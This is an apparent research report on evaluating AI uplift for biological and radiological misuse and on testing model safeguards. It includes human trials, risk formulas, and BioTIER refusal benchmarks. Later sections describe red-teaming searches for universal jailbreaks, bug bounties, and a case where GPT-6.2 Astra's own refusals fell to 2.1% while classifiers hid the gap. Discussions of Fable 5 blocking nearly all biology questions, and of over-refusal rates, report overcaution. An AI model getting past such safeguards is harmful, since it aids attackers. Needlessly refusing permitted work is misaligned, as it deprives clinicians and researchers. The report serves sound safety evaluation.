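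Amazon also compared the experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success with the record of real plots. It set two thresholds for each domain, one for using a weapon at all and one for causing mass casualties, and only the radiological plans exceeded both. But the radiological threshold for using a weapon was only 7%, because three of 42 recorded plots had led to the use of one, while the chemical threshold was 55%. A plan with the same estimated chance of success could therefore count as reliable in one domain and fall far short in another. The comparison also used only plans made with the model's help, so it cannot show what the model added.

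Before releasing the model more widely, Amazon trained it on examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content filter. When Amazon repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The paper gives no figures for the retest, so it is unclear how much less the model helped, or whether a more determined user could still have got that help.

Amazon's trial suggests that a model can improve a non-expert's radiological planning even when it adds little in biology, which is a reason not to judge the other domains by tests in biology. Radiological misuse is the only domain with confirmed uplift, yet it is among the domains that developers test least. The result is consistent with Anthropic's view that materials are the main obstacle to radiological misuse, since participants did not have to obtain anything.

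### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues used proxy tasks in biology that people can do entirely on a computer. The 57 participants, all novices in biology, worked on eight sets of tasks and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific training and some programming experience, did the coding and design tasks, and most did only one. Unlike Anthropic's participants, those with AI could use several companies' models and compare the answers.

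With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, though they still got most answers wrong. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, with and without AI.

Novices with AI did better than those without on seven of the eight sets. They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four sets with an expert score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for the experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so part of the novices' advantage over them could have come from having more time. The results for the written questions also depend on only ten people, however many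 questions each answered.

Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while the novices with AI scored 25.3%. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. They may have rejected good advice because they could not recognise it. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which people with AI beat the best model working alone, 27.8% to 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of its questions posted in full online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early.

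Novices were also poor judges of their own work. When people with AI said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally certain people in the control group. An attacker who cannot tell good advice from bad might waste months on a plan that could never work, which offers some protection but not a reliable one.

About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the safeguards hardly hindered misuse, but that conclusion is too strong because the tasks were scientific questions with legitimate uses. A model that answers them may still refuse an explicit request for help with a weapon.

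### Trials with trained biologists and chemists

In more recent trials, Anthropic has often recruited people with doctorates. It calls them non-experts because they have no background in weapons. In one trial for Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders looked for 18 kinds of critical failure, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

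Twelve people who used a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards wrote protocols with an average of 4.3 critical failures. Ten people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Mythos Preview's users did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only internet access. The best protocol still had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete one. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8, or a tenth of the possible failures, would be a notable result.

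This threshold depends on how close the protocols are to working, not on the control group's score, so it avoids the ceiling that limits a multiple. But a group of very skilled biologists might meet it with little help from the model, so researchers still need a control group to tell how much the model contributed.

The trial also shows how easily conditions can affect a comparison between models. In an earlier round, users of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the 6.6 averaged by users of its successor. But the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while later groups had three. With ten people in each group, chance could also explain the difference. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the task without a human partner. It averaged 4.0 failures over five runs, about the same as the people it had helped.

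Control groups have since become smaller or disappeared. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. It reports a significant uplift, but one unusually good or bad chemist in a control group of three could change the result considerably. In biology, five teams of three developed plans with the model, and Anthropic reports no group that worked without it. The teams said the model had given them moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had at least one critical gap.

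Anthropic has also run a harmless exercise on protecting a crop from disease. It gave every team the model and compared general biologists with plant specialists to see whether the model could make up for missing expertise. In June, two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

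Both rounds suggest that the model closed much of the gap between generalists and specialists. They do not measure uplift, because nobody attempted the task without AI. The estimate of working days and the participants' own views (seven of nine in September said the task would have been impossible without the model) are useful impressions, but people can badly misjudge how they would have managed without it.

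### Why the trials disagree

Amazon found the least uplift in biology, but Anthropic found a great deal there, as did Zhang and colleagues. Differences between the models may explain part of this, but Amazon did not name its model, so outsiders cannot compare its general ability in biology with that of Claude Opus 4. Time may also have mattered, since Amazon's volunteers had six hours to write a plan and Anthropic's had up to two days. Zhang and colleagues recorded their participants' best answers at intervals and found that people with AI kept improving on most sets of tasks, while the control group's scores barely changed. A short trial could therefore miss some of the help that a patient attacker would get.

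The choice of measure can change which result looks most alarming. The table gives average scores from Anthropic's 2025 trial and from four of the task sets that Zhang and colleagues used.

| Trial and task | Control group | With AI | Multiple | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, planning with Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.7 | 17 |
| Anthropic, planning with Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.5 | 38 |
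| Zhang and colleagues, virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 23 |
| Zhang and colleagues, human pathogen questions | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 31 |
| Zhang and colleagues, a coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61 |
| Zhang and colleagues, long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −5 |

The multiple for the virology questions is more than twice the one for planning with Opus 4, but the gain in points is much smaller. Decision rules based on multiples and on points can therefore conflict. Opus 4's gain of 38 points is almost four times the minimum effect that Amazon required, and Sonnet 4's gain of 17 points also exceeds it, but neither model reached Anthropic's multiple of 2.8. Amazon also required statistical significance and scored plans differently, so we cannot say that either Claude model would have failed Amazon's test, but a developer's choice of rule can clearly matter as much as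 the model's performance.

The long virology task is the only one of the eight sets on which AI did not help. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper. Finding the right source is a large part of such a task, so a control group that already has it needs much less help. The models did not have the paper and had to look for it. The researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests, so this result is less reliable than the others. Still, it suggests that uplift depends heavily on what information people already have.

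Uplift also depends on how well people use the model. Anthropic's chemistry testers found that Mythos 5 helped people more if they knew more chemistry and were better at questioning it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices often did worse with the models than the models did alone. The same model could therefore produce more uplift a year after release than it did in the trial, because people had learned to use it better.

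## Do high scores mean a real attack would be easier?

Models now outscore virologists on written questions about laboratory problems and can improve the plans that non-experts write. In a real attack, someone would also have to do the physical work, with equipment and materials that most tests leave out. Experts disagree about how much easier a model can make that work.

### The dispute over practical skill

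Those who are more worried argue that models already supply much of what a novice lacks. Harvard's Belfer Center regards lower barriers as the most immediate risk, because models can help people work through procedures, find out what went wrong and replace some of the know-how that once took decades to acquire. Anthropic contrasts this with the internet, where information is often contradictory and websites cannot help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process.

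Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on attackers lacking tacit knowledge. They discuss a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, which shows that a determined individual can master difficult practical tasks. But his case involved explosives, not living organisms, and we cannot infer from one success how many others tried and failed.

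Sceptics think people who worry about high scores overrate knowledge that can be written down. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that weapons development also depends on tacit knowledge, on combining many stages of work, and on building a lasting organisation of people and equipment. A novice might learn each step from a model and still be unable to make them work together.

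The historical record gives the sceptics some support. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the most common explanation for the absence of terrorist attacks intended to start an epidemic is that they are technically difficult, so people rarely attempt them. However, almost all of that record predates capable AI models, so it is evidence only that the barriers were high without AI.

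SecureBio scientists respond that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented problem takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that some dangerous outcomes may not require it.

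Jia and her colleagues argue that basic skills are common, citing the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international biological engineering competition each year. These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of those students had teachers, colleagues and a working laboratory, which a lone attacker would lack. The numbers also have no bearing on the sceptics' argument about combining stages.

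Automation could make manual skill less important. In a demonstration for *ABC-Bench*, a model wrote programs that had a laboratory robot carry out a routine procedure, and all three trials succeeded once the model had corrected its errors. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have gone further with AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn requests written in plain language into experiments. But Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some equipment failures. The person making the request needs less expertise only because the laboratory's staff supply it.

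### Trials in real laboratories

The most direct way to test these arguments is to give novices a model and a laboratory and see what they can do. The largest such trial took place between June and August 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people).

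Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, which used harmless materials but together resembled laboratory work with viruses. The researchers told them what to achieve, but not how, and taught them only safety and a general introduction to using AI. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 added in August, and the researchers had the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

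The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from the models reducing the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

The range is so wide because very few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Even if ten people with AI had finished, twice as many as in the control group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

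The models seem to have helped more with parts of the work. In a task that involved growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks.

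Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped, but this is not certain, and for those models and conditions it is unlikely to have raised the chance of success to much more than two and a half times what it was without AI. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers planned the analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

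Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the sceptics' view that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. But many participants may not have used the models well. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model may give better advice when given an image of a failed experiment. However, people who used the models more heavily, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

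*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. All ten could use the internet, and five of them could also use OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024.

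Three of the five people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished. If the model had made no difference, chance would produce a final gap at least this large in its favour about half the time. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups and makes the model's effect harder to isolate.

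The Los Alamos researchers think trials like theirs should focus on how a model helps, because groups will usually be too small for a firm statistical result. While preparing the trial, they tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The model they used in the trial did not seem to have this problem, but its long answers sometimes slowed people down.

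In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight participants and found no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many had suggested, although the procedures were fairly basic.

These three trials show how much the difficulty of the task matters. A model has little room to help if nearly everyone can do the task without AI, as in Anthropic's pilot and to some extent at Los Alamos. When almost nobody can finish even with AI, as with the core tasks at Active Site, the final success rate is a poor measure of how much the model helped along the way. A better trial would use a task of intermediate difficulty and measure progress at each stage.

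All three also provided a working laboratory, so they could not test whether a novice could set one up or obtain the materials. That could make a model seem more useful than it would be to an attacker starting from nothing. The short time limits could make it seem less useful, as in the planning trials.

### What has changed since 2025

The Active Site result applies to the models of mid-2025 and to people who were still learning to use them. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. One of the trial's senior authors, in an article for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), recommends repeating such studies about every six months. The trial cost $1.9 million, but the author thinks it is harder to find people who can run one than to fund it.

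A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that newer models might have helped more. In one task it studied, people had to choose the right materials and method before they began the physical work. The choice required only a computer, so a good model should have been able to help.

The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several options, and their notebooks showed that they later used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%.

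That higher figure may overstate the novices' practical skills, because people who made the right choices may also have been more careful or able in the laboratory. Still, many participants had failed before manual skill could matter. In the conversations, the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

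Newer models still make serious errors in similar work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan a common kind of DNA experiment. GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the comparison, passed 27% of the tasks that required it to develop a procedure. It failed all ten attempts at 14 of the 50 tasks. Its failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required would notice the mistake.

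A novice might therefore have to try several of the model's plans in the laboratory to find one that worked, which would take time and materials.

The null result from 2025 is good evidence that high scores on written tests did not mean large gains for novices at the time, but it is weak evidence about late 2026, because models have since improved at some of the steps where people failed. We can't estimate the new effect from test scores alone, because the earlier scores led experts to expect too much. Before the Active Site trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without.

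### What developers' tests leave out

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, criticised developers' tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), before the results of that trial were known. They examined what eight companies had published. About 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were automatically scored question sets. They argue that a low score on such a test is reassuring, but a high one is ambiguous because the questions leave out so much of the real work.

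Their main example is the physical side of weapons development. Written tests cannot measure manual skill, and they barely cover whether someone could obtain a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention. Ho and Berg do not think these omissions make the risk negligible. Many people already have access to laboratories, and virologists do not generally rank manual skill far above the other obstacles. They concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections to Claude Opus 4, even though the company's tests did not prove that the model could help an amateur make a weapon.

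Developers have partly accepted the criticism about physical work. In September 2025, Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. The Forum and Sentinel Bio also funded the Active Site trial. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced 100 routine tasks that require models to interpret raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that tests based on the tidy images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary experiments. The new tasks are closer to laboratory work, but they still don't measure whether a person can do that work.

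Ho and Berg also object that outsiders often cannot tell what a test measures. Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed grading scheme could reveal which dangerous tasks a model does well. Ho and Berg accept this but argue that it does not explain why companies leave out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores or who did the red teaming. Companies also have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result can bring extra restrictions. Ho and Berg therefore suggest giving more weight to outside testers, who could check the hazardous details in private.

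### From a score to an estimate of risk

Even a perfect laboratory trial would measure only how much a model changes a person's chance of success. To estimate the risk to society, we also need to know how many people would try and how much harm a success would do. In the simplest case:

*extra harm per year = number of people who try per year × increase in their chance of success × harm from one success*

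Suppose a model raises the chance of success by two percentage points, and each success does 1,000 units of harm. The table shows how the expected extra harm depends on the number of people who try.

| People who try each year | Extra successes each year | Extra harm each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (one per century) | 0.0002 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 100 | 2 | 2,000 |

The same test result can imply a negligible risk or a very large one. Suppose researchers are unsure whether the increase is one percentage point or four, and the number of attempts could be any of those in the table. The highest estimate of harm would be 40,000 times the lowest. A trial that measured the increase exactly would still leave a 10,000-fold range, because it would not measure how many people would try.

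The simple formula also assumes that the model does not affect how many people attempt an attack. If a model made an attack seem more feasible, more people might attempt one. Doubling both the number of attempts and the chance of success would quadruple the expected harm.

Righetti's report for GovAI makes this conversion for one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately tries to start an epidemic. It separates the calculation into six quantities:

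- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share who could make a suitable virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack would start an epidemic
- the number of deaths that would follow

Righetti estimated these from past cases, comparisons with other kinds of events, interviews and a forecasting survey. He then considered a future model that increased the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a complex virus from 1% to 11%, and helped people produce satisfactory attack plans. The number of people able to do the work would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. Almost none of them would want to, but a larger pool would probably include more of the few who did.

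On these assumptions, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%. Righetti assumes that one attack in five would start an epidemic, so there would be an attack about every 20 years instead of every 130. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures are averages over many possible years, most with no deaths and a few with a great many.

The 90% ranges are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without the model's help and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Much of the uncertainty, such as how often attacks start epidemics, is common to both estimates, so the overlap between the ranges does not mean that the model might make no difference. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and made their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

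*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a larger survey of 46 experts and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The increase is similar to Righetti's, but the two studies define the event differently, and both depend heavily on expert judgement. Experts who overestimated how much AI would help in the Active Site trial could also be overestimating its effect on epidemics. According to the senior author's article for METR, the trial's result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

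The Active Site trial is also evidence against the ten-point increase that Righetti considered, at least for the models and people it tested. The difference it measured on the core tasks was about −1 percentage point, with an approximate 95% range of −10 to +7. The trial could not rule out a doubling of a low success rate. Its tasks were also only a partial stand-in for the work in Righetti's scenario, and a patient attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks. A repeat with current models would be most useful if it reported the change in percentage points as well as the ratio, because the number of additional people who could succeed depends on the percentage-point change.

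Righetti's higher estimates also assume that nobody adds further protections, so effective safeguards would lower them.

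## How are a model's safeguards tested?

A public model has several safeguards, and each can fail separately. If testers examine only the finished product, a strong safeguard can hide the failure of a weak one, so they test the safeguards one at a time as well. They also need to know how often the safeguards block legitimate questions.

### Four kinds of safeguard

Developers build one safeguard into the model itself by training it to refuse dangerous requests. But a simple choice between answering and refusing works poorly in biology, because a question may have a harmless general answer and a dangerous detailed one. OpenAI therefore introduced "safe completions" with its GPT-5 models in 2025. This training focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than on guessing what the user intends. The model can explain a subject in general terms and leave out details that would help someone cause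 harm. OpenAI found that the resulting answers to dual-use questions were safer than those of o3, an older model with ordinary refusal training.

The next safeguards are classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers. An attacker who gets the model to cooperate still has to get both past them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a newer kind of classifier that monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer before it is complete.

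Other safeguards apply to accounts. A person's messages may look harmless individually but worrying together, so OpenAI runs automated checks across conversations. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, the model can also refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk.

Vetting allows developers to exempt some people from the other safeguards, an arrangement they call trusted access. Anthropic, for example, manually vets users before exempting them from its classifiers.

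### Attacking the safeguards

Red teaming for ability and red teaming for safeguards need different experts. A biologist measuring ability has to judge whether the model's advice is right. Someone attacking the safeguards has to find a way past them, and can succeed without knowing whether the answer would work in a laboratory. SecureBio's virologists do some of both, examining what a model knows and how willing it is to answer high-risk questions.

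Results from safeguard tests can also go out of date faster than results from capability tests. A model's abilities stay much the same until its developer changes it, but its resistance to attack can change in a day if someone finds a new weakness or the developer fixes an old one. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the next attacker may succeed.

Red teams mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer many different dangerous questions. An attacker with one could get help at every stage of a project, instead of an occasional lucky answer. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used expert staff, outside testers and automated attacks to look for weaknesses. The automated search for universal jailbreaks took more than 700,000 hours of computing, equivalent to one chip running for 80 years. OpenAI said it would continue the search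 after release.

Some of OpenAI's jailbreak tests target the model without its classifiers and use attackers that adapt during a conversation. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, fixes the weakness and tests again. It also tries old jailbreaks on new models, because a weakness can return. Newer models are not always more resistant. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of its GPT-6.2 models after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks decline.

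Bug bounties bring in testers the developer did not choose, who may think of attacks its own staff would not. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited specialists to find one jailbreak that would get answers to all ten of its chemical and biological questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions and offered $25,000 for the first complete success, with smaller awards possible for partial ones. It was open from April to June 2026, and participants had to apply. In July, OpenAI (2026) made it a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Anthropic also uses bounties to test its classifiers, and searches for universal jailbreaks already in wide circulation.

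A bounty that nobody wins is reassuring only if enough capable people tried. If 100 equally skilled people make independent attempts and all fail, we can be 95% confident that such a person's chance of success is below about 3%. If only ten people try and all fail, the limit is about 26%. A developer that reports "no universal jailbreaks found" therefore needs to say how many people took part and how long they spent. Even then, the result applies only to the questions in the challenge and to people willing to attempt it for that reward.

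### The missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its public release. OpenAI supplied several versions of the same model, from one with no safeguards to others with the full production set.

In one of its tests, SecureBio asks a model to carry out an openly hazardous biological task on a computer. With its classifiers off, the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of them under the same conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous material in the task with something harmless and then kept helping. SecureBio thinks that this substitution reduces the direct risk, but that the help could still be useful to someone working with dangerous material.

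The refusals mattered because the model was good at the task. The version without safeguards scored about 70%, slightly less than the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra. The new model's knowledge of biology had also changed little, so a tester who measured only ability would have had no reason to suspect that it had almost stopped refusing.

SecureBio reported the problem to OpenAI on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. With its classifiers off, the updated model refused every request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

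In the versions with production safeguards, classifiers blocked every request, so the public was never exposed to this weakness. But a test of the finished product alone would have given a perfect score both before and after the repair, and nobody would have learned that only the classifiers were stopping the requests.

SecureBio wants the model to refuse hazardous requests by itself because attackers may get past the classifiers and developers may switch them off for trusted users. A developer could also fail to apply them to some of its traffic. As a rough illustration, suppose classifiers miss one hazardous request in 100. If the model refuses 98% of hazardous requests by itself, about 2 in 10,000 get past both safeguards. If it refuses 2.1%, about 98 in 10,000 do. These figures assume that the two safeguards fail independently. In practice, a request that gets past one may be more likely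 to get past the other, which would reduce the benefit of having both.

The perfect score after the repair comes from the same test that exposed the problem. If OpenAI had taught the model to refuse only that kind of task, the score would have been just as high. Refusals on hazardous tasks that OpenAI had not seen would be better evidence that it had fixed the general problem.

### Measuring both kinds of mistake

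A test made up only of hazardous requests has another weakness, which is that a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. SecureBio's *BioTIER* avoids this by also scoring answers to legitimate questions. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review. They fall into three tiers:

| Tier | Prompts | What it covers | Who should get an answer, according to SecureBio |
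|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Narrow topics with the highest risk | Only vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including safe questions about sensitive subjects | Everyone |

A model for the general public should refuse the 398 prompts in the upper two tiers and answer the other 144. SecureBio gives the model each prompt ten times. If the developer's system does not block the request, three smaller AI models vote on whether the reply contains what the user asked for. A useful answer with a warning counts as an answer, and a vague reply that avoids the question counts as a refusal.

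SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the hazardous prompts, and most answered more than 98% of the legitimate ones. The strictest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also answered the fewest legitimate prompts, at 76.3%. When SecureBio first tested GPT-5.5, in May 2026, it refused 67.2% of the hazardous prompts and answered about 98% or more of the legitimate ones.

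Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly answered about 14 prompts and wrongly refused about 34. GPT-5.5 wrongly answered about 131 and wrongly refused at most about three. The benchmark cannot show which result is better, because that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A wrongly answered prompt could matter far more than a wrongly refused one, or not at all if the answer was inaccurate or easy to find elsewhere.

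Ten of the 24 themes in the legitimate tier are deliberately close to the boundary, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made most of its mistakes on those themes, so its score of 76% does not mean that it refuses a quarter of ordinary biology questions. SecureBio also found that Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

An overall refusal rate can hide where a model fails. Beam refused 67.3% of prompts in the middle tier but only 62.9% in the most dangerous one, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. SecureBio also found one high-risk theme on which most of the 52 models answered every prompt. For each of the four strictest models, that theme, which SecureBio leaves unnamed for safety reasons, accounted for more than 40% of the prompts the model answered when it should have refused. A developer could make its model much safer by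 correcting that one weakness, without refusing more questions about the rest of biology.

BioTIER measures how a model responds to direct requests. It doesn't include jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English, and it doesn't score the accuracy of the answers. A model could therefore score well on BioTIER and still help a determined attacker.

### Why the tests continue after release

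SecureBio first realised that BioTIER scores could change quickly when it retested four models in July 2026, weeks after their first test, and found that three had changed substantially. It now runs the benchmark regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes the first results from these runs, for October and early November.

| Model | Period in 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused | Legitimate prompts answered |
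|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 46% → 74% | Almost unchanged |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67% → 52% | Almost unchanged |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80% → 68% | Almost unchanged |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 95% → 95% | Almost unchanged |
| Grok 4.7 | October to November | 88.5% → about 80% | Slight increase |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | Almost unchanged, near 99% | 37% → 57% |

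How a model refuses can indicate what changed between tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the refusals in its first test, but almost all those in the second were blocks by the surrounding system. SecureBio infers that Google added or tightened a classifier after release. The changes in Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 also came from blocks outside the models.

A system card describes a model's safeguards at or just before launch, so it may not be an accurate guide to the model's risk a few months later. This matters most when the safeguards have weakened. GPT-5.5, for example, answered about 60 more of the 398 hazardous prompts in July than in May. More encouragingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused many more hazardous prompts, with almost no effect on legitimate ones.

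### Claude Fable 5 and the cost of blocking too much

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* warns that refusing whenever in doubt could affect clinicians, students and researchers. Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It had promoted the model for drug discovery, but the system sent biology questions to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes an immediate backlash from AI researchers.

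Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user, and the company had not yet developed a classifier that could separate dangerous requests from harmless ones precisely enough. Waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everybody, including people with no interest in biology.

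Legitimate and dangerous work can look very similar. Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also argues that sophisticated attackers know how to make a dangerous project look like ordinary research. It therefore built a safety margin into the classifier, so the classifier blocks some requests that are very probably harmless.

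In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, the system redirected about 85% fewer biology requests. Fable 5 could now help users with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork, and doctors could use it for more clinical tasks. But the system still redirected questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design (by then to Claude Opus 5), so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

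The 85% figure covers only one kind of mistake. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but doesn't say how many it misses or whether that number rose. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser standard for what to block.

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless requests if attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a million biology requests come from attackers, and a classifier blocks 99 of them but also blocks 5% of the harmless requests, or about 50,000. Even if that number fell by 85%, to about 7,500, nearly 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm the 99 attacker requests could have led to and on what the other users lose. Fable 5's users lost less than they would have from a plain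 refusal, because a weaker model still answered them.

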